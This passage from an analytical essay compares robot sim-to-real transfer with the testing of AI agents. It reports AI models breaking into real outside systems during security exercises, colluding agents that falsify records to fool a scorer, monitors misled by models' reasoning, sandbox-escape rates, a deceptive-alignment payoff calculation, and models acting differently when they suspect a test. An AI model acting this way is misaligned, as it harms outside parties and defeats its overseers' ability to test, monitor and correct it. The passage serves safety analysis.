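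Designers could add random forces, as OpenAI did for the block. A policy trained this way might learn to hold a magnet firmly, but it couldn't learn to expect the pull, because random pushes have no consistent direction, while magnets always pull together, and pull harder as they get closer. Sometimes a firm hold is enough, as general robustness was for ANYmal in mud. Irpan accepts that designers would add magnetism if they thought it mattered, but he is more worried about effects nobody has thought of.

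He concludes that randomization trades engineers' design time for computing time. If a simulator covers a wide range of friction values, nobody has to measure friction precisely, but training takes longer, as it did for OpenAI's block task. OpenAI's engineers still had to calibrate the hand and give the simulated Rubik's Cube bevelled edges like those of the real one. The amount of design work that computing can replace depends on the task, and extra computing can't make up for a force that the simulator leaves out.

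OpenAI's timetable gives a rough idea of the work involved. According to Irpan, the team took two months to solve the Rubik's Cube with a simulated hand, another year to turn a block with a real one, and 14 more months to solve the Rubik's Cube with the real hand. Getting the real hand to work took 26 of the 28 months, though the team must have spent some of that time on hardware and computer vision.

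Irpan didn't claim to know whether rich simulators and enormous computing power would eventually be enough, or whether randomization would only ever prepare a robot for training on real data.

### Contact and touch

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, writes that simulated data work well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but are "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. Gripping an object involves changing contacts between edges and surfaces, slight deformations, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

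Simulators also simplify contact to save time. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators often treat contact as occurring at single points, or as if small springs separated the surfaces. These shortcuts can produce internal forces that don't exist in reality and grasps that are unstable for no physical reason. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) states that many common simulators violate conservation of energy or momentum, and avoids the problem by generating training data without simulating dynamics.

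Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, goes further in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He mainly criticises the plan of companies such as Tesla and Figure to teach robots manual skills from videos of people. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already found good ways to capture them. Speech recognition, for example, builds on methods that telephone engineers developed for sending voices over wires. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

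Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Each fingertip has about 1,000 sensors for light pressure, and video captures none of what they detect.

The argument also applies to simulators, because engineers can't check simulated touch without good recordings of real touch. But it doesn't show that all dexterity requires touch. The woman eventually lit the match, though she could still feel with the rest of her hand. OpenAI's hand turned a block without using its fingertip sensors, though that success depended on choosing a task the hand could do without them.

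Brooks also doubts that a policy is the right thing to learn, because people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch, whereas a policy maps the current sensor readings straight to an action. This objection is weaker, because policies with memory, like OpenAI's, can keep track of what they have already done, which could include their place in a plan.

### Simulation as a substitute for real data

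Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the company Physical Intelligence, argues more broadly in the 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes for a robot's own experience can supplement real data but not replace it. These substitutes include simulations, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers. Levine calls them sporks, after the utensil that is a compromise between a spoon and a fork.

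Simulated data help when a model applies what it learned in the simulator to the real world. Levine argues that stronger models will do this less, because they can better tell the two apart. Designers can hide the differences, but then they withhold information that a capable model could have used.

Levine explained part of this in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why simulators work for pilots but not for robots. Levine replied that pilots practise knowing they will have to fly a real aircraft, whereas a model trained on several kinds of data just learns to do well on each one, like someone playing a flying game. Simulator exploitation can arise in the same way, since a player who only wants a high score has no reason to avoid the game's errors.

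Two groups have run experiments that bear on Levine's claim. Both used co-training, in which a policy learns from a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations by imitating them. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, taught an arm to push a T-shaped block to a target position, using camera images. They minimized

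L = αL_real + (1 − α)L_sim,

where L_real and L_sim are the policy's errors in imitating the real and simulated demonstrations, and α is the share of training examples that are real.

With 10 real demonstrations alone, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 real trials, and co-training on the best mixture of real and simulated data raised this to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, co-training raised successes from 10 to 19. Performance still dropped almost discontinuously as α, the share of real data in the mixture, approached zero. Adding simulated demonstrations improved performance only up to a limit, and adding real ones raised that limit.

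Wei and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the policies' internal activity. It distinguished simulated from real inputs every time after the policy had processed the images, and 74% to 93% of the time just before the policy chose an action. The policies had evidently kept this information because it helped them act. To find out why it helped, the team replaced the real world with a second simulator and made the two simulators look identical. This improved success when their physics matched but lowered it when their physics differed. Telling the policy which simulator it was in restored the lost success.

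In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in harder tasks, such as fitting a nut onto a peg and hanging up a mug. A small classifier could again tell the two kinds of data apart almost perfectly. The team also worked out how much real data influence an ideal policy of this type:

real share = w·p_real / [w·p_real + (1 − w)·p_sim].

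Here w, like α above, is the fraction of training examples that are real, and p_real and p_sim measure how closely the examples in each dataset match the current observation and a possible action. If w is 0.1 and both datasets match equally well, the real data have 10% of the influence. If the policy represents simulated scenes so differently that p_sim falls to a hundredth of p_real, the influence of the real data rises to about 92%.

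Lei and colleagues directly tested the effect Levine describes. When they trained policies to represent two simulators more differently, average success fell from 52% to 47%. Removing the difference entirely is also harmful, because the policy then can't distinguish which actions suit the real world. The best policies represent what the two settings share but still distinguish between them.

Neither group tested whether stronger models benefit less from simulation. Both used the same small vision network throughout, and it could already distinguish simulated images from real ones. The best evidence on stronger models comes from human video. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that as they pretrained a robot model on more varied robot data, such video became more useful and the model's representations of people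 and robots overlapped more in their plots. With the most varied pretraining, adding video of people at work raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32% to 71%.

Levine helped to write that paper, and it counts against the simplest version of his claim. The overlap doesn't prove that the model couldn't distinguish the substitute from real data, since Lei and colleagues found representations that overlapped in similar plots but were easy to separate. A strong model may be able to tell the two apart and still learn more from the substitute than a weaker model would. Levine said in the interview with Patel that powerful models trained on real data get much better at using other sources. He seems to think that real data must come first. On the podcast Automated in 2026, he still considered collecting the right real-world data central to progress.

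If Levine is right, though, that stronger models will transfer less from simulation, a policy's simulated score would become a worse predictor of its real performance, and training only in simulation would become riskier as models improved. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the differences between simulation and reality from the policy would be safe only where the physics already matched. SkyDreamer's masks, which hid everything but the gates from the racing drone, fit this pattern, because its engineers could model the drone's flight well. For poorly modelled tasks, the alternative is to include real data in training, but engineers then need a safe way to collect it.

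### The missing failures

Published successes can't show how often sim-to-real transfer works, because researchers rarely write up tasks they abandoned. Suppose they attempt 100 tasks, 30 transfer, and they publish 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures. The literature will then contain 24 successes and three or four failures, a success rate of about 87%. If 70 of the tasks had transferred instead, the published rate would be about 97%, only about ten points higher even though the true rate had more than doubled.

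The real proportions of successful and failed transfers are unknown. In Irpan's experience and that of people he had talked to, randomizing the modelled effects sometimes worked, but the unmodelled ones more often caused too much trouble. He also noticed that many of the best published transfers involved vision, or tasks whose dynamics either didn't matter or were easy to simulate. This is one person's informal impression from 2019, but it includes failures that were never published.

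Selection also occurs within papers. Lei and colleagues tried three mixtures of real and simulated data for each of three tasks, with 30 real trials each, and their reported averages use the best mixture for each task. Averaging over all the mixtures gives lower figures:

| Training data and method | Success with the best mixture for each task | Success averaged over all mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 28% (no mixture to choose) | 28% |
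| Plain co-training | 51% | 39% |
| Lei and colleagues' new method | 70% | 54% |

Co-training still beats real data alone, and the new method performs best. But anyone who had to choose a mixture without real trials should expect results closer to those in the right-hand column. Three earlier techniques that the team tested did no better on average than plain co-training, which is another kind of result that often goes unpublished.

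Some of the robot studies report failures, such as OpenAI's with a sphere and RESET's on a humanoid. These results help show where transfer fails, but they come from projects that also had successes to report.

Selecting for successful cases makes it hard to predict what will happen with a new task, but it doesn't undermine the ablations. ANYmal's policies failed with poor motor models and worked with a good one, and that is true no matter how many other robots never walked.

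### How far the boundary has moved

One reply to this view is that the set of well-modelled tasks keeps growing. ANYmal's joints were not well modelled until Hwangbo and colleagues recorded how they behaved. Walking looks like an easy case for simulation partly because engineers have since solved it. If "well-modelled" just means that transfer worked, the claim that only well-modelled tasks transfer can never be wrong. For the claim to be testable, someone has to judge the model before testing the policy.

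Wei and colleagues came close to doing this, because they set the error in the physics themselves. Their standard simulator ignored momentum, and replacing it with one whose physics exactly matched the target improved success by 15.5%. Making the error worse, by moving the block's centre of mass, had less effect. For this task, eliminating the remaining error mattered more than reducing a larger one, which counts against the view that a roughly correct simulator is enough.

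Jang (2021), who had seen simulation as a "crutch" for learning, describes a change of mind. *CyberDemo* (2024) challenged the common belief that demonstrations collected on the real robot are the best way to teach it a task. Aljalbout and colleagues list assembly and rearranging objects on a table among the tasks that have transferred, and both involve a lot of contact. The humanoid ladder-climbing and table-tennis results widen the range of tasks further, though mostly with rigid objects.

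For precise contact, recent work often mixes simulated and real data instead of relying on simulation alone. *HyperSim* (2026) treats training with no real data and training with a small amount as separate options. Wei and colleagues tested mixing with two simulators, using data from the target simulator in place of real data. Doubling the target data cut the policy's error in predicting actions by about a third. The same improvement took about four times as much data from the ordinary simulator, so mixing can be worthwhile if simulated demonstrations are easy enough to produce. However, a policy trained this way has already learned from the real system, so its success is a less strict test of containment than zero-shot transfer.

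Soft objects are harder to model. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies trained with rigid objects may behave unexpectedly with deformable ones. They also describe a residual model that corrected the simulation of a soft, air-driven arm, so engineers can model some soft systems. Cloth handling seems to depend more on real demonstrations. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who observes that robots have learned to fold towels by imitating hundreds of short recordings. Folding towels is a relatively easy task because a robot can do it by pinching and pulling, with a precision of one to three centimetres and no sense of touch.

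Robots are starting to handle tasks that depend on touch. The PTLD policy uses touch to reorient objects with a real robot hand, although the test for success was looser on the real hand than in simulation. Brooks points to a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, where a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached and controls the robot's fingers by moving their own. The robot hand's sensors record what it touches, but the person feels only the forces at the joints, so the recordings capture much less than a human hand would feel.

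Despite progress, the sim-to-real gap still limits the value of simulated data, according to *Active Generative Simulation* (October 2026). The paper says that an exact match may be impossible when the simulator lacks the target setting. Its researchers therefore try to choose which simulations are worth generating, because too broad a range can make a policy worse. The first step in Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe for successful transfer is to represent every variable that matters for the task. Engineers could do that for a walking robot once they had measured its motors, and they may eventually do so for fingertips, but someone must first know what the variables are.

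## The view that open-ended agents break the conditions for containment

A general software agent reads and writes text, runs programs and uses other people's services. Its developers can train it across varied simulations, as roboticists do, but the robots also had favourable circumstances that such an agent may lack:

- The possible states were bounded. Swift's policy received 31 numbers, and its designers knew what each one meant and roughly how far it could range.
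- The physics didn't react to being modelled. ANYmal's joints behaved the same way after Hwangbo and colleagues had measured them as before.
- Failure was cheap and visible. A simulated fall damaged nothing, and a real one usually happened in front of people who could stop the trial.
- The policy had no stake in which world it was in. The cube-turning policy's memory held information about its simulator, but the policy had nothing to gain by behaving differently on the real hand.

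The robots came much closer to meeting these conditions than an agent with internet access does, but they did not meet them perfectly. ANYmal crossed mud that its simulator did not include, and Swift raced against people who could react to it.

### Situations that nobody planned for

Chen and colleagues' proof about randomized training would require a family of simulators that covers everything a general agent might encounter, and nobody can write down such a family. Several incidents in 2026 began with situations that the testers had not intended.

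*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. Each model was doing a security exercise in which it had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

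Claude Mythos 5 put harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access gained from one of them to enter a company's database. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the target and broke into a stranger's system instead. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional one in its exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work, and it eventually entered an outsider's machine.

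Impossible tasks also contributed to other incidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received accidentally impossible tasks. In a smaller incident at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a model given another accidentally unsolvable test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure.

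Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It has now added such tests, much as Miki and colleagues rebuilt their simulated stairs after policies exploited the sloping faces. Both repairs are sensible, but a stair has only a few properties that matter to a walking robot, while Anthropic calls the range of conditions in which a model might misbehave "vast".

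The incidents occurred under unusual conditions. The models had been instructed to carry out attacks and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents show that testers overlooked important situations, but they can't show how often users encounter similar ones.

### Surroundings that react

People and other programs respond to what an agent does, whereas friction stays the same when a policy learns to use it. For example, the operators of the software library removed Mythos 5's harmful code within an hour. Robots also struggle when their surroundings react, as Swift did when it collided with its opponents.

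An agent can also react to the test. OpenAI's agents had read a paper describing their benchmark and concluded that a checker would examine the record of their actions to see whether they had found each answer in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the checker to disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it, including falsifying their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. According to METR, the agents seemed to want information about the scoring more than the answers.

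OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received credit. Their behaviour therefore depended on their mistaken theory of the test as well as on the test itself. Anything that researchers publish about a benchmark may also become part of what the next agents know, whereas publishing a paper about a motor's delay doesn't change how the motor responds.

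The agents also influenced one another, which testing one agent alone would not have revealed. Some gathered information for the others at the risk of ruining their own chances of passing, and more than 90% of those active on the board when the attack began soon joined it.

### Failures that are hard to see

Anyone watching can tell that a robot has fallen over, but Anthropic found its first three incidents only after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what models wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts, so an incident from January 2026 came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had an AI model review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases of similar severity. Meanwhile, the failures had harmed outsiders.

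Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another, but the monitored model's explanations can mislead the monitor. When Anthropic gave one of its monitors the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the case of the internal research model, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

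Written reasoning may also become less informative, because a model that needs to write less down leaves less for a monitor to read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. The Chinese-language news summary 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of their figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model.

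Taylor and colleagues also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts a program's access. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, while earlier models did so in less than 15%. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 0.36 × 0.45 = 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core safeguard, but Taylor and colleagues see no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse on its own.

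### Which incidents were simulator exploitation

Simulator exploitation requires a gain in score from a simulator's error, and the incidents differ in how closely they fit that description:

| Models | What they took their surroundings to be | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Real systems outside the task | Attacked outsiders while trying to exploit the scoring |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation | Explained away strong evidence that it was wrong |
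| Anthropic's internal research model | A sealed copy of the internet | Investigated, reached the wrong conclusion and acted on it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Did not check whether it had permission |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Did not check whether it had permission |

The closest case is OpenAI's agents, which looked for flaws in the test that would earn them credit for tasks they could not solve. The agents themselves did the optimizing as they ran, rather than the training process. METR did not see them find a general way past the scoring during the period it investigated, so this was largely attempted exploitation. But it went beyond anything a robot did, because the agents left the test environment in search of an exploit. A walking policy can exploit a sloping stair only inside the simulator, and it does no harm until somebody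 puts it on a robot. Comparing the agents' simulated and real scores would not have captured the damage.

"Containment" here can mean keeping an agent inside a sandbox, which is a security problem, or keeping the sim-to-real gap small, so that the agent's tested behaviour predicts its real behaviour. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Isolation would have protected the outsiders, but it would not have made the models any less willing to attack them.

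Anthropic's four incidents were not simulator exploitation, because the harmful actions did not benefit from a simulator error. In the clearest cases, the models mistakenly treated the real world as a simulation.

Exploitation may have occurred earlier, in training. Some of Anthropic's training tasks used imitation websites, and models sometimes paid with someone else's card or reset other people's accounts, explaining that none of it was real. An imitation website has no customers to harm, just as the Delft drone's simulator had no motors that could overheat. If these actions helped the model earn reward, they count as exploitation. Anthropic found such behaviour in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, but it became less common as training went on, whereas reward for it should have made it more common. Anthropic suggests a simpler explanation, that models trained largely in simulations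 may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, but it did not find a definite root cause.

It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model chose its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

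A separate incident at UK AISI also supports this view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. The model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive the project's maintainer.

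Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it knows it is in a simulation. That seems right, since the model's claim may be partly an excuse.

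### An agent with a stake in which world it is in

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe a more troubling possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training selects a policy for its behaviour and does not directly set its internal workings, so a sufficiently capable policy might turn out to be an optimizer itself, searching for actions that serve some objective it has acquired. They call such a policy a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may match the one its designers are training for, or may only lead to the same behaviour in training.

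In deceptive alignment, the policy behaves well in training because doing so serves a different objective. The policy must care about what happens beyond the current training step, understand that training will change it if it behaves badly, and expect the threat of being changed to end eventually, for example when it is deployed. It then has a reason to work out whether it is still being trained or tested.

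A little arithmetic shows why this would undermine testing. Suppose that such an agent assigns a probability q to being in a test. Misbehaving in the real world would gain it B, measured by its own objective. Misbehaving in a test would cost it L, because its developers would notice and retrain it. Misbehaving pays only if

(1 − q)B > qL, or equivalently q < B/(B + L).

If the loss is nine times the gain, the agent behaves well whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a test, so even a slightly suspicious test will produce good behaviour. More varied tests, the software equivalent of domain randomization, don't help unless the agent mistakes some of them for the real world. Varied simulators improved robot policies because the policies had to work in all of them, but this agent gains by distinguishing tests from the real world. Cannell's proposal to raise agents without any concept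 of simulation is one response to this problem.

The 2026 incidents do not confirm the possibility that Hubinger and colleagues described. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or were trying to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did try to hide what they had done, but METR saw them reason only about fooling the automated scorer, not about fooling people.

However, tests can be misleading even when a model has no such long-term plan. The model only needs to have learned, for whatever reason, to act differently in situations that look like tests.

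### What models do when they suspect a test

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test that Taylor and colleagues describe, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It did not necessarily conclude that it was, but no walking policy has ever considered the question. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

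Suspecting that it is in a simulation can make an agent behave better or worse. In September 2026, Anthropic built simulated versions of its security incidents and found that models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Their suspicion seems to have made them behave worse, presumably because they thought nobody could be hurt.

In another experiment, a hint that it was being tested made a model cheat less. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated almost as often with the line (53%) as without it (57%). peralice did the work in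 a couple of days and describes it as very tentative.

These results are easier to reconcile if a model's behavior depends on what kind of test it thinks it is taking. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in actual use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure made a large one. The correct purpose and an incorrect purpose shifted its success rate in opposite directions. A model may therefore be more willing to break things when it thinks it is in a hacking contest than when it thinks its conduct is being examined.

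All six models did worse in the tests than in actual use, so their sim-to-real gaps were negative. Safety tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is, just as false collisions in Zhou and colleagues' simulator made a robot policy look clumsier than it was. This is reassuring about those models in those situations, but developers can't assume the gap will also be negative for a different model, or for a test whose purpose the model correctly identifies.

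### What the improvement in Claude models shows

Defenders of containment can reply that developers found the faults in Mythos 5 and largely trained them out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Two models released between them had already improved in Anthropic's simulated incidents:

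| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Runs with an attempt to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic also ran something close to an ablation. While training Mythos 5, it left out a few tasks designed to teach models to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a larger and more varied set of such tasks. The models were evaluated on scenarios that were not part of the training and scored from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more severely twisting evidence to justify what they wanted to do. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the new version averaged 2.8. This is good evidence that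 the training changed how the model reasons in simulations, including ones it had not seen.

Whether the improvement extends to the real world is harder to tell, because Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and breaks out of the sandbox at a rate h when it doesn't. If it recognizes a fraction r of the tests, the measured rate is

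(1 − r)h.

If h = 39%, as for Mythos 5, a model that recognized 92% of the tests would have a measured rate of 0.08 × 39% ≈ 3.1%, even though its behaviour in situations it took to be real would not have improved.

That is an extreme assumption, and some evidence counts against it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports an analysis in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. If recognizing tests explained most of the improvement, Opus 5.5 should have broken out of the sandbox noticeably more often than Mythos 5.2, but the two models broke out at almost the same rate. The comparison is weak because it involves only two models and the signs were measured in audits rather than in the sandbox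 tests. It is also unclear whether suspicion lowered the breakout rate at all, since suspecting a simulation seems to have made Mythos 5 more reckless.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measured how often its model recognized tests but said little about how this changed the model's behaviour. The people closest to the evidence have not settled the matter either. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

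An experiment on an older model suggests a way to test whether the improvement is genuine. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that a situation was fake or suspicious. The model then misbehaved more and less often mentioned being tested. Some of its good behaviour apparently depended on recognizing tests, although suppressing a signal may also disrupt a model in other ways. Repeating this experiment with Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox would be more informative than another low score. If the rate stayed near 3%, the case for a genuine improvement would be much stronger.

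Developers can also make tests harder to recognize. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and simulates how a new model would behave in the same situations. Swift's designers similarly recorded errors on the real track and put them into the simulator. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI also paused internal use, turned the observed failures into tests, and found that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

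That last comparison matters most, because it includes the real trial that made the robot results persuasive. The comparison works best for mistakes that are common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate. For rare, serious mistakes, developers have to rely on long periods without a failure. After n independent runs with no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, so a million clean runs would suggest a rate under three in a million. But this holds only for situations like those tested, and if someone would have noticed a failure.

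## Which ingredients did the containing

Hwangbo and colleagues (ANYmal), Andrychowicz and colleagues (the cube-turning hand) and Kaufmann and colleagues (Swift) each combined several precautions against simulator error. If the same precaution had been decisive in all three cases, it would be a good candidate for a general method. The table compares their precautions.

| | ANYmal | Cube-turning hand | Swift |
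|---|---|---|---|
| Real data behind the simulator | Under 4 minutes of joint movements | A few minutes of finger movements | Flight recordings and controller logs, then about 50 seconds of racing |
| Randomization | Narrow: masses, joint positions, centres of mass | Wide: physics, delays, noise, random forces | None for the drone's physics; random draws from measured position errors |
| Memory in the policy | Short history of joint readings | Learned internal state | Only its previous action |
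| Limits on actions | Target joint angles; penalty for abrupt changes | One of 11 preset changes per joint, then smoothed | Thrust and rotation rates; penalty for abrupt changes |
| Limits on sensors | Only the robot's own motion and joints | No touch or joint-angle readings | 31 numbers instead of images |
| What the ablation removed | The learned motor model | Groups of randomizations; memory | Measured errors and realistic aerodynamics |
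| Where the ablation ran | Real robot | Real hand | Simulation |

Wide randomization and a learned memory were important only for the hand. All three teams used real measurements, restricted what the policy could do, and tested on the machine. This suggests measurement mattered most, but three successes can't prove it, because failed projects may have had the same features. For example, the researchers whose cube policies transferred poorly to the LEAP Hand had also measured their hardware.

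The limits on actions and sensors deserve more attention than they have had. Andrychowicz and colleagues provide the best evidence for them, though they did not present it as an ablation. When they locked the hand's wrist, the average score in simulation hardly changed, from 43.4 rotations to 44.2, while the average on the real hand rose from 18.8 to 26.4. Removing one movement narrowed the gap between simulation and reality without changing the physics. The comparison is rough because each policy had only ten real trials, the trials were run at different times, and the locked-wrist policy had extra training.

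### Why randomization worked for the cube but not in the drone comparison

When trained without randomization, the cube policy performed very poorly on the real hand. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated comparison, a drone policy trained with randomization could not finish a lap once either the aerodynamics or the position estimates became realistic. These results are compatible because the cube experiment removed randomization from a calibrated simulator, while the drone comparison added it to a much cruder one.

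The starting point matters because randomization spreads values around a centre. Suppose the true air resistance on a drone is 10 units. A simulator that assumes 4 and varies it by 50% either way covers 2 to 6, so the policy never trains with the true value. A simulator that assumes 9 covers 4.5 to 13.5, which includes it. Widening the first range would eventually include 10, but the policy would then have to handle many simulated drones unlike the real one. Hwangbo and colleagues warn that training for robustness in this way can reduce performance. That loss matters more for a drone that has to win races than for a robot hand that can turn a cube cautiously.

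The form of the error matters too. Swift's position estimate drifts, so its errors tend to persist from one moment to the next. Random noise that changes at every step imitates drift poorly because a policy can average it out, so Swift trained on whole curves of error. Andrychowicz and colleagues handled a simpler version of the problem by adding an offset fixed for each episode and fresh noise at each step.

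Randomization around a poor model was not enough for the drone, but the Delft team's racer relied on randomization that started from measured values. A fairer test of randomization would add randomized physics to Swift's corrected simulator and fly the resulting policy on the real track.

Randomization can easily get too much credit. Aljalbout and colleagues list champion-level drone racing among its achievements, but Kaufmann and colleagues state that they did not randomize the drone's dynamics. The term "randomization" fits only their treatment of position errors, whose range came from real flights.

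### Random forces instead of random physics

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, set out to find which transfer methods work best in practice. They tested ten combinations of training method and policy type on a real robot arm, in 469 trials covering three tasks:

- In reaching, the arm had six seconds to bring its tip within 1 cm of a point above the table.
- In pushing, it had eight seconds to push a puck to within 3 cm of a target.
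- In sliding, it tilted a cardboard plate to make an object slide to within 2.3 cm of a target, without letting it fall off.

One of the methods left the simulator's physical properties fixed and pushed the simulated robot and objects at random. In simplified form, the equation of motion becomes

M(q) dv/dt + c(q, v) = τ + f_contact + f_random,

where q and v are the positions and velocities of the joints and objects, M is their mass matrix, c collects effects such as gravity, τ is the motor torque, and f_random is a new random force at every step, averaging zero. The table gives success rates in simulation and then in reality for policies without memory. There were 21 real trials per method for reaching and for pushing, and seven for sliding.

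| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 100%, then 19% | 100%, then 19% | 100%, then 0% |
| Randomized physics, delays and noise | 99%, then 62% | 55%, then 33% | 40%, then 0% |
| Random forces | 100%, then 86% | 100%, then 81% | 78%, then 14% |
| Random forces plus observation noise and delays | 99%, then 71% | 64%, then 38% | 56%, then 0% |

Random forces had the highest real success rate on every task. Their advantage in reaching, 18 successes against 13 for full randomization, could be due to chance, but their advantage in pushing, 17 against 7, is much harder to explain that way. However, the fully randomized policy also pushed poorly in simulation, so part of its trouble was learning the task. Almost every method failed at sliding, and the best succeeded in only one of seven trials. Valassakis and colleagues conclude cautiously that random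 forces did no worse than the more complex methods.

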